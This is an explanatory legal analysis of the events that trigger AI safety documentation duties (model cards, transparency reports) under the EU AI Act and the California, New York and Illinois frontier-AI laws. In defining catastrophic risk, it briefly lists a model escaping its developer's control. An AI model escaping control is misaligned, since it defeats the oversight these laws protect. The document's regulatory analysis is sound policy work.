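# When AI safety documents fall due: deployment, market placement and making available as legal triggers

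## What a documentation trigger is and what it consists of

A documentation trigger is the event that makes a developer's duty to document the safety of an AI model fall due. The European Union and three US states now impose such duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and several of those companies had promised similar documents before any legislature acted. Most of the duties fall due when the developer takes a particular step with the model. In the EU's AI Act that step is "placing on the market", the first supply of the model on the EU market. In the laws of California, New York and Illinois it is "deploying", or making the model available to a third party, and in the companies' own pledges it is usually a "public release". These steps can happen months apart for the same model, though the phrases sound interchangeable. Until the relevant step occurs, the developer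 may keep its test results to itself.

### The documents and who waits for them

The most familiar safety document is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's properties, intended uses, test results and known limits. Some large developers instead publish a system card, which also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. California law requires a "transparency report", but a developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card, according to the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

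For smaller developers, that report need only give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

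In the EU, most of this documentation never reaches the public. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the AI Act's main documentation rule, requires a developer to draw up technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, can see on request. The developer must also prepare separate documentation for firms that want to build the model into their own products. It must publish only a summary of the training content.

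Each of these readers loses something when a document comes late. A person who uses a model before its card appears has only the developer's marketing to go on. A firm that builds a product on the model is worse off, because it also has legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such firms need the documentation both to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Regulators need time to react before a model spreads, especially when the developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work), since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. California's legislators found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that mandatory reporting was necessary to give the government and the public "timely and accurate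 information".

### The path of a model

A model's life usually begins with pre-training, the long and expensive run in which it acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the model's "lifecycle" from this run, excluding the smaller experiments before it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on narrower data and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to turn it into a usable assistant or agent.

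Once the model works, the developer's staff start using it, often for programming and research, and can do so for weeks or months before any outsider sees it. The developer may then give outside evaluators access, such as a government institute or a specialist testing firm. Selected partners may get access next, typically business customers who try the model on real work under a confidentiality agreement. A public preview follows, sometimes labelled "experimental" or "beta", in which anyone can use the model but the developer describes it as unfinished. At general availability, the developer declares it a finished product, open to all customers. The developer continues to update the model after that, sometimes under the same product name.

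The order of release stages varies. Partners may get access before evaluators have finished, some previews never become finished products, and a developer that publishes weights can go from internal use to worldwide distribution within hours.

At least three of these stages could reasonably be called the release. A partner company would date it from the start of its own access, a journalist from the preview, and a sales department perhaps only from general availability. California's law requires the transparency report to give the model's "release date", but "release" is not among the law's twelve defined terms. The law does define "deploy", and it ties the duty to produce the report to that term.

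After an update, it may be unclear whether a model is still the same one. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of that model's lifecycle, and the developer must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout. California and New York require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

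### Five parts

Any documentation trigger has five parts: who owes the document, which model the rule covers, which act counts, who must receive access, and how long before or after the act the document is due.

Who must produce the document can depend on size, role or both. California's duties fall on a "frontier developer", anyone who has trained or begun to train a sufficiently large model, so a company becomes one long before that model is ready to sell. The EU's duties fall on a "provider", who develops a general-purpose model, or has another company develop one, and places it on the market under its own name. Read strictly, that definition excludes a company until its model reaches the market, although the Commission expects some notifications well before then. Penalties may apply to fewer companies than the duty does. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote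 the state's law in 2026, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but only those above the revenue threshold face civil penalties for failing to do so.

Whether a model is covered usually depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. All three states' laws follow California's approach, and in California and New York the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model that was below the threshold after pre-training can therefore cross it later, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

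The act and the recipient are separate choices for whoever drafts the rule, though they are easy to confuse because most acts that count consist of giving someone access. A drafter can keep the act ("make available") and vary the recipient, which might be a third party, a customer or the public. California's definition excludes third parties who receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A trigger can also have no recipient. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a compute threshold. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training starts, when there is no model for anyone to access.

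The last part is the interval between the triggering event and the deadline. California and New York require the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the developer has no grace period. Another rule might allow two weeks or a month.

An invented case shows how much each part of the trigger matters. A developer with revenue of $2 billion has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model on 1 February, a testing firm gets access on 1 March, twenty partner companies start using it on 1 April, a public preview opens on 15 May, and general availability follows on 1 July. The starting rule, which resembles the state laws, requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish a report no later than the day it first makes the model available for use by a third party other than a tester. Each later row changes one part of that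 rule and keeps the other four.

| Part altered | Altered wording | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| None | The starting rule | 1 April |
| Who owes it | Only developers with revenue above $5 billion | Never |
| Which model | Only models above 10^27 operations | Not unless later training passes that figure |
| Which act | Declaring the model generally available | 1 July |
| Who receives access | A member of the public | 15 May |
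| Who receives access | Any third party, testers included | 1 March |
| How long | Within 30 days after the act | 1 May |

If only "a third party" is changed to "a member of the public", twenty companies work with the model for more than six weeks before anyone can read about its risks. The first two changes remove the duty, but a developer can do little about them because they depend on its revenue and compute. The act and the recipient depend on how the developer chooses to stage a launch and what it calls each stage, so it can delay reporting mostly through these two elements.

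### Where the triggers come from

The EU's AI Act is the broadest source. Its rules for general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the starting date for models, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings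 duties to evaluate it, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Developers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. All of this rests partly on the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has announced that it will enforce its own reading until then.

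The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary text that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories write a general safety framework and then, for each model, a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies the decision to accept the remaining risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regretted that the public will see little of this, because signatories have to publish summaries only under limited conditions. Meta declined to sign. Most of the developers concerned did sign, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and those that did not must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other means.

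The American state laws share a template. They define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 can require a full risk assessment in the EU and nothing in California. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as of early December 2026, is the only one in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in March 2026 that copied much of California's wording. Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and independent audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).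 The starting date for transparency reports in Illinois is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, gives 2028 for those too, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the frameworks and audits as postponed. The thresholds may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though this review need not cover the definition of "deploy".

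The first safety commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a set of them at the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Neither set has a compute threshold. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and each company had to decide for itself which models qualified. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert years of such commitments into public accountability. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish its own safety framework and comply with it, so the state can enforce the promises the developer makes there, including promises about when it will publish.

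## The EU AI Act: the first supply of a model on the Union market

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on documenting general-purpose models, lists what "providers" of such models must do but names no date or triggering event. The trigger is in the definition of a provider, which depends on two further definitions, so a developer has to read all three in Article 3 to find out when its documents fall due.

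### Three definitions and one duty

In Article 3(9), "placing on the market" means making a general-purpose AI model or an AI system available on the Union market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), "making available" means supplying the system or model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. Under Article 3(3), a model's "provider" is the individual, company or public authority that develops or commissions it and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. All three definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

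Article 53 therefore binds a company only once it has supplied the model in the Union. Since the article allows no extra time, the documentation must exist by the day of that first supply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fit this reading, because they require documentation "for each model placed on the market".

However, the Act does not use the word "provider" entirely consistently. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, and so before it meets the definition of a provider. The duty to give early notification of large training runs also applies before the definition is met. How far the Act reaches into the development phase remains unclear. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the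 draft and final guidelines, the AI Office had said it would clarify this, but the final text contains no significant explanation.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the file for the AI Office must cover the model's architecture, its training process and data, and its use of computing power and energy. The documentation for firms that build on the model must cover its intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the technical requirements for integration, and the developer must provide it without waiting for a request. A downstream firm will notice if that documentation is missing at launch, but a missing file for the AI Office could go undetected for much longer because the developer provides it only when the Office asks.

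Because of the words "under its own name or trademark", the duty falls on the company that brings the model to market, whoever trained it. If one company commissions a model from another and then releases it, the European Commission treats the commissioning company as the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

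### What counts as supply on the Union market

The Act does not define "supply". Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, lists software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs) as ways to place a model on the market. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere, so supply includes giving someone remote access to a model.

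The phrase "distribution or use" covers recipients who pass the model on, such as a software company that builds it into its own product, as well as those who only use it themselves. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to such a company in the Union, even if the company's product is still months from release. The documentation can therefore fall due before any consumer has seen the model.

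"Union market" refers to where the supply takes place. The location of a developer's headquarters is irrelevant, because Article 2 also applies the Act to providers established outside the EU. Supply confined to other countries does not trigger the Act's deadlines. Orrick notes that the Commission tied the examples in the final guidelines to the Union or European market, and eight of the nine use such wording.

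Whether an activity is commercial does not depend on price. A company's free chatbot is still part of its business, even if the company earns its money elsewhere. The Act's partial exemption for open-source models supports this, because it would be unnecessary if giving a model away could never count as placing it on the market.

It is harder to say whether a university group places a model on the market by publishing its weights if the group trained it purely for research. The guidelines count an upload to a public repository as placing on the market, yet the definition still requires a commercial activity. The European Commission hints at its view in a footnote on why it changed the compute threshold for general-purpose models after the public consultation. The footnote describes models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research as unrepresentative of those the Act should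 cover. The Commission gives no test for recognising a non-commercial group, and many university laboratories have company funding.

### The Commission's nine examples

Paragraph 53 of the guidelines lists nine ways a model can reach the market. The table shows where the model itself normally ends up in each case.

| Example in the guidelines | Who normally holds the model afterwards |
|---|---|
| Software library or package | The user |
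| API | The developer or its hosting company |
| Upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for download | Anyone who downloads it |
| Physical copy | The recipient |
| Cloud computing service | The cloud company |
| Copy on a customer's own infrastructure | The customer |
| Chatbot on a website | The developer or its hosting company |
| Mobile application in an app store | The developer, unless the model runs on the phone |
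| Internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union | The developer |

In the first eight examples, the relevant event is the model first becoming available in the Union by the route described. Article 3(9) refers to the first making available of any kind, so a developer that opens an API in March and a chatbot in June has placed its model on the market in March. None of the examples depends on whether the developer regards the model as finished, and none sets a minimum number of users, so a copy on one customer's servers is enough. The example about internal processes differs from the others because it can apply even if nobody outside the company receives anything.

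Under Recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. The European Commission repeats this rule in paragraph 56. Launching a chatbot in the EU therefore sets the due date for the model's documentation, even if customers cannot reach the model in any other way. Since the amendments of July 2026, the AI Office has also supervised most systems that companies build on their own models, so one body can now check both the chatbot and its model.

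### Product law and the hosted model

The European Commission wants developers to read its examples in line with the 2022 Blue Guide, its handbook on EU rules for products such as toys, machinery and radio equipment. Those rules have long used the terms "making available" and "placing on the market", and the AI Act adopted their definitions almost unchanged. The Blue Guide is not binding either, but it is the obvious place to look up what the terms mean.

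Under the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another property right in it, after manufacture is complete. A sale, loan, lease or gift counts, and the product need not physically change hands. An offer can be enough, such as an advertisement for goods the manufacturer has already made.

A manufacturer does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, by showing it under controlled conditions at a trade fair, or by handing over pre-production units for testing while they are still in the stage of manufacture.

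The Blue Guide also applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual product, not to the product type. If a company has sold the same washing machine since 2023 and stricter rules take effect in 2025, each machine it first supplies from then on must meet the stricter rules, even if it is identical to machines sold earlier.

These rules only partly suit a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers and answers requests over the internet. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights, so they acquire no ownership or possession of anything. On the Blue Guide's test alone, this looks more like a service than the supply of a product. The AI Act largely settles that hosted access counts as supply, because Article 3(10) includes supply for "use" and recital 97 lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. A recital cannot override the articles of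 a law, but it can help a court interpret them, and a developer would struggle to persuade a court that the Act leaves out the most common way of selling access to a model.

The rule about individual products is harder to apply to models. A hosted model has no obvious unit, since it would be absurd to count each server copy, customer account or request as a separate product. Even for downloadable models, counting each download as a separate product would make every later download a new placing on the market, so the two extra years that the Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 would have little effect. The Commission avoids this by treating the model as one thing that is placed on the market once.

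The 2026 amendments show that lawmakers knew of the problem in other parts of the Act. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, once a company has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk AI system on the market, later units of the same type share its grace period as long as the design does not change. The regulation contains no equivalent passage for general-purpose models.

The exclusion for pre-production units raises the most difficult question. A manufacturer can usually tell when prototyping ends and production starts, but an AI developer goes on training and adjusting a model after release, so it could describe almost any limited trial as a test of an unfinished product. The Blue Guide's wording helps somewhat, because it covers transfers for testing or validation. Supplying a model to an outside firm that probes it for faults and reports back to the developer fits that description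 well, but supplying it to a company that uses it in its own business does not, even if the developer collects comments from the company's staff.

Product law could also make the date earlier. If an offer is enough to count as supply, a developer that invites EU customers to join a waiting list for a model it has already trained might be supplying it before anyone can log in. The Commission seems unlikely to enforce such an early date, because its examples refer to models that are available.

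### New versions of an old model

Article 3(9) covers only the first supply of a model on the Union market, so applying it requires deciding when a model is new. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle starts at the large pre-training run, so the developer's later work never produces a new model. The reason is that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins when developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), store weights at lower precision so that a model takes less compute to run (quantisation), and combine the weights of several models (merging).

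Suppose a developer completes a pre-training run in January 2026 and opens the resulting model to EU customers in May. Over the summer it puts the model through much more reinforcement learning, and in November it sells the result under a new name. Customers will regard the November version as a new model, and it may be far better at finding security flaws in software, for instance. On the Commission's reading, however, the model was placed on the market in May, and the November launch is not a placing on the market. The developer must update the existing documentation, but the launch does not require it to produce a new set.

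| What happens in the EU | Is there a new first supply? | Documentation under Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases the first model from a new pre-training run | Yes | A full set |
| It retrains that model heavily and sells it under a new name | No | An update of the existing set |
| It replaces the model with one from a new pre-training run but keeps the product name | Yes | A full set |
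| Another company modifies the model with more than a third of the original training compute and releases it | Yes, by that company | Documentation of the modification |

The Commission's approach spares developers from compiling a complete new file after every small adjustment, while keeping their duties in force after a model goes on sale. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and mitigating the risks throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The disadvantage is that a major new version may arrive without any event that fixes a date for its documentation. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such an event has occurred, because version numbers are a marketing choice and developers seldom disclose which of their products share a pre-training run.

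The April 2025 draft of the guidelines treated a developer's changes to its own model differently. *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes two categories. Some changes produced a "new distinct model", which needed its own documentation and, where there was systemic risk, its own risk assessment. All other changes based on the same large pre-training run produced a new version, for which the developer only had to update its existing documents. The final guidelines dropped this distinction, so a developer's further work on its own model cannot count as a new model.

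The Commission kept a version of that idea for companies that modify someone else's model, citing the Blue Guide's principle that a product "may be considered as a new product" after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The original developer could use three times that amount on further training and would still have the same model.

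The European Commission justifies the rule for outsiders by pointing out that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That is a good reason to make the modifier responsible, but it does not explain why the developer's own modifications, however extensive, should never count as a new model. If the Commission expects a change of that size to make a significant difference to the model, it should expect the same difference whoever makes the change.

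The gap is widest for older models. Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards. The original developer, however, appears to have until 2 August 2027 to comply, even for a much-improved version released in late 2026, if its model was on the market before 2 August 2025 and all its later work belongs to the same model. The documentation for that version could then arrive months after customers started using it. The Commission might resist this result, but it follows from the guidelines' definition of a model.

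A developer can also merge the weights of two models from separate pre-training runs, one already on the EU market and the other never released. The guidelines mention merging as a reason for taking a broad view of a model, but they do not explain which model's lifecycle the merged model would join. If it joins the lifecycle of the model already on the market, a developer could bring an undocumented model to market as an update.

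### The exclusions for research and testing

A developer might also argue that an early release is only research, a claim that three provisions of the Act address. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

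The research exemption in Article 2(6) is of little use to a commercial developer, because a model that a company trains to sell does not have research as its sole purpose, however much research goes into it. It is also not clear how a model that is not part of a system could meet the exemption's condition of being "put into service", since Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, as supply to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use.

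The research exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) end once the developer places the model on the market, so they cannot help to decide when that happens. A developer that gives a model to outside companies and calls the arrangement research must first show that it has not supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. If it has, the exclusions have already ended, and if it has not, Article 53 does not bind it anyway because it is not yet a provider.

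The sentence about real-world testing in Article 2(8) matters more for AI systems than for models. Article 60 sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before they reach the market, under a testing plan. The Act has no such procedure for general-purpose models. A developer that lets outsiders try a model in real conditions therefore loses the Article 2(8) exclusion and has no approved procedure for the trial. But losing the exclusion does not by itself make the documentation due, because Article 53 still depends on a first supply.

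### What the 2026 amendments left in place

The amendments of July 2026, often called the AI Omnibus, did not change any of these provisions. They revised only the paragraphs of Article 2 on regulated products and data protection. In Article 3, they reworded the definition of a safety component and added definitions for smaller companies. They did not change Article 53, and in the chapter on general-purpose models they changed only how the Commission handles codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, but it must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

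The guidelines have been stable too. The Commission approved their content on 18 July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates their formal adoption to November 2025. The summary describes the same nine routes to market and the same rule about pre-training runs. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop. Because the rule about pre-training runs appears only in the guidelines, the Commission could bring back the April 2025 distinction between new models and new versions without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

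## California, New York and Illinois: making a model available to a third party

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer owes its transparency report when it "deploys" a frontier model. The three laws define that word almost identically and do not use the concept of a market. Their definition is simpler than the EU's and covers some access that the AI Act may not, such as access given without any commercial purpose, but it relies on several words that the states have not defined.

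### The definition of "deploy"

SB 53 added California's definition of "deploy" to the state's Business and Professions Code as section 22757.11(e). In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for any of four purposes: use, modification, copying and "combination with other software". The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

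A developer makes a model available, and so deploys it, once an outsider can use it, even if the outsider has not yet sent a request. Opening a waiting list is probably not enough, because nobody on the list can use the model yet. Under the EU's older product rules, by contrast, an offer can be enough.

One recipient is enough, and it need not be a customer or a member of the public. Any one of the four purposes is also enough. "Use" covers people who type into a chatbot and companies that send requests through an API. "Modification" covers a customer who fine-tunes the model, and "combination with other software" covers a firm that builds it into a product. "Copying" matters most when a developer publishes weights, because it covers a recipient that stores and redistributes the model without running it.

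SB 53's definition of deployment does not mention payment or commercial purpose, so a developer that gives its model away still deploys it. The definition also does not require a user in California. The state's earlier law on training data is narrower. According to the legislative digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), that law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data before a system or service is "made publicly available to Californians for use". SB 53's definition omits both "publicly" and "Californians", so a court comparing the two laws would probably conclude that legislators intended SB 53 to cover private access and access outside the state. A developer with no connection to California could still argue that the state has no power over it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

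### Access for developing or evaluating the model

The exclusion lets a large developer give outside evaluators access to a model before publishing its report. The report must describe how far those evaluators were involved in assessing the model. If giving them access counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the report before they could start.

The excluded work must concern "the frontier model" itself. A software company that uses the model to develop its own product is not developing the model, so its access counts as deployment. "Evaluating" is less clear, because the act does not limit it to safety testing. A company on a two-week free trial is also evaluating the model in the ordinary sense, to decide whether to buy it. If the exclusion covered such trials, a developer could let hundreds of prospective customers try a model before publishing anything about its risks.

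Many recipients will both evaluate a model and use it, and the act does not explain how to tell which purpose is primary. Suppose a developer gives a bank free early access. Forty of the bank's programmers use the model every day in their normal work, and four of them send the developer a weekly report on its mistakes. By amount of use, the primary purpose is programming. But the exclusion refers to the developer's purpose in making the model available, and this developer may have wanted only the reports. It could therefore claim the exclusion even though the bank uses the model mostly for ordinary business.

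The act does not address changes of purpose either. A testing firm might finish its tests, keep its access and start using the model to write its own software. The most sensible reading is that the developer deploys the model when it allows this new use, but it may not know that the use has changed.

SB 53 supports a narrow reading of the exclusion. Section 5 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to inform the public in good time. A broad reading of "evaluating" would delay that information. The legislative history gives little guidance on this point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarises the definition of "deploy" but leaves out the exclusion.

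### What the developer must publish

Section 22757.12(c) lists what the transparency report must contain.

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must add summaries of |
|---|---|
| Address of its website | Its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| A way for people to contact it | The results of those assessments |
| The model's release date | How far third-party evaluators were involved |
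| Languages the model supports | Other steps it took to follow its safety framework for this model |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | |
| Intended uses | |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | |

Nothing in the left-hand column concerns test results. A smaller developer could comply with a single page that does not mention safety, although the act encourages it to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

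For a large developer, the risk summaries cover the assessments it made under its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews those assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, so the assessments should be complete before the report is due. The act does not prescribe any particular test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

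The developer must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website, so sending it to the recipients under a confidentiality agreement would not be enough. A developer that gives even one company access for ordinary use must therefore reveal publicly that the model exists. This gives developers that value secrecy a strong reason to describe early access as evaluation.

The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

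In California, as in New York, only large developers face a civil penalty for a missing or late report. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The act also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, whatever their employer's size.

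### Subsidiaries, contractors and governments

SB 53 does not define "third party". It defines an "affiliate" as a person who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner, but uses the term only to calculate whether a developer exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that gives a model to a sister company has to decide for itself whether that company is a third party.

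If every separate legal entity is a third party, the developer deploys the model when the sister company's staff get access. If the whole group counts as one party, a conglomerate could let tens of thousands of people in dozens of subsidiaries use the model without publishing a report. Developers will probably prefer the second reading, with some basis, because people do not usually call a company's own parent a third party and the revenue test treats the group as a unit. But the legislators had defined "affiliate" and could easily have excluded affiliates from the definition of "deploy".

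In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor wrote of models that "an unaffiliated third party" had modified, which implies that a third party can also be an affiliate. This is weak evidence, because the memo was about incident reports and the phrase does not appear in New York's amended law. The Illinois act provides slightly better evidence, since it describes a developer's outside auditor as a "third party" and separately bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. If the term already implied independence, much of that ban would be unnecessary. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so it is a third party whether or not the term includes affiliates.

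Contractors raise a similar problem. Someone hired to write training examples is helping to develop the model, so the exclusion covers that access. But a developer might also let an outside accounting firm use the model to prepare the developer's own accounts. Although the firm is a separate business, it is working for the developer much as employees would. Legislators sometimes distinguished contractors from employees, as when they removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. That does not settle whether a contractor using the model on the developer's behalf is a third party.

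A government agency is a third party in the ordinary sense of the term, and the definition makes no exception for agencies. Under section 5, however, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a federal contract forbids a developer to disclose that a model exists, the developer can probably withhold the report. A contract that does not mention disclosure would not create such a conflict. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent clause.

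### The release date

SB 53 does not define "release date", so the term could mean the date of deployment, the opening of a public preview or the start of general availability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the duty as publishing a report "for each released model", which suggests that its staff treated release and deployment as the same event.

In at least one provision of the act, release must mean something other than deployment. A large developer's framework must cover, among other subjects, the security of "unreleased model weights". Companies that sell access through an API usually keep the weights secret, so they can deploy a model for years while its weights remain unreleased.

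The difference affects whether outsiders can check that a report was on time. Suppose a developer lets twenty companies use a model from 1 April, then publishes its report on 15 May and gives that day as the release date because it is when the public first gets access. The report was more than six weeks late, but the matching dates would give a reader no reason to suspect it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its framework, so an ambiguous release date would probably not breach it. The Attorney General could still sue a large developer for publishing late, but would first have to learn about the earlier access.

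A developer that follows the law and publishes its report on 1 April has to state a release date. If "release" means general availability, that date may be months away and may change. The act does not expressly require the developer to correct the report if the date changes.

### New York: the same words with a limit to the state

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act got its current wording from a bill the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition of "deploy" in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's word for word, including the exclusion. New York also leaves "third party" and "release date" undefined.

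New York's deadline is also the same as California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases it as before or at the time of deployment. The list of contents is identical, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The firm also calls the two states' safety frameworks identical, which is slightly too strong because New York, unlike California, requires large developers to describe their procedures "in detail".

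New York added a territorial limit, so its act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly within the state. If part of a development team works in New York City, the act covers the model even if no one in the state can use it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company headquartered elsewhere can still fall under the law.

New York's territorial limit can also affect the date. Suppose a developer with no staff or servers in New York gives a Texas company access to a model on 1 April and a New York company access on 15 May. California requires the report by 1 April. New York's act does not cover the model until the New York company gets access, so its deadline is 15 May. If some of the developer's engineers had trained the model in New York, the act would have covered it from the start. The New York deadline would then also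 be 1 April, because the Texas company's access counts as deployment wherever the third party is.

Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, as is Empire AI, a research consortium. California's act has no academic exemption.

SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to interpret "deploy", and the legislature dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. New York's act authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt implementing rules. That office could define "third party" or "release date" for New York, and because California's act uses the same wording, courts and developers there might pay attention to the definitions.

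### Illinois: a wider exclusion and a stricter format

Illinois used the same definition but widened the exclusion. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted version of SB 315, access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The added word, "researching," would clearly cover access for a university group that studies how a model represents concepts internally. In California and New York, the developer would have to argue that such a study is a form of evaluation.

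The research must still concern the model. A pharmaceutical company that uses a model to search for new drugs is doing research with it, so a developer that gives the company access has deployed the model. But the word "researching" probably makes disputes more likely, because a recipient can easily describe work done with a model as research into what the model can do.

The enacted Illinois text postpones only the safety framework and audit requirements to 2028. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so the duty to publish them begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. During 2027, large developers must therefore summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, although Illinois will not yet require them to have a framework. Most will need one anyway, because California already requires it and New York will from 1 January 2027.

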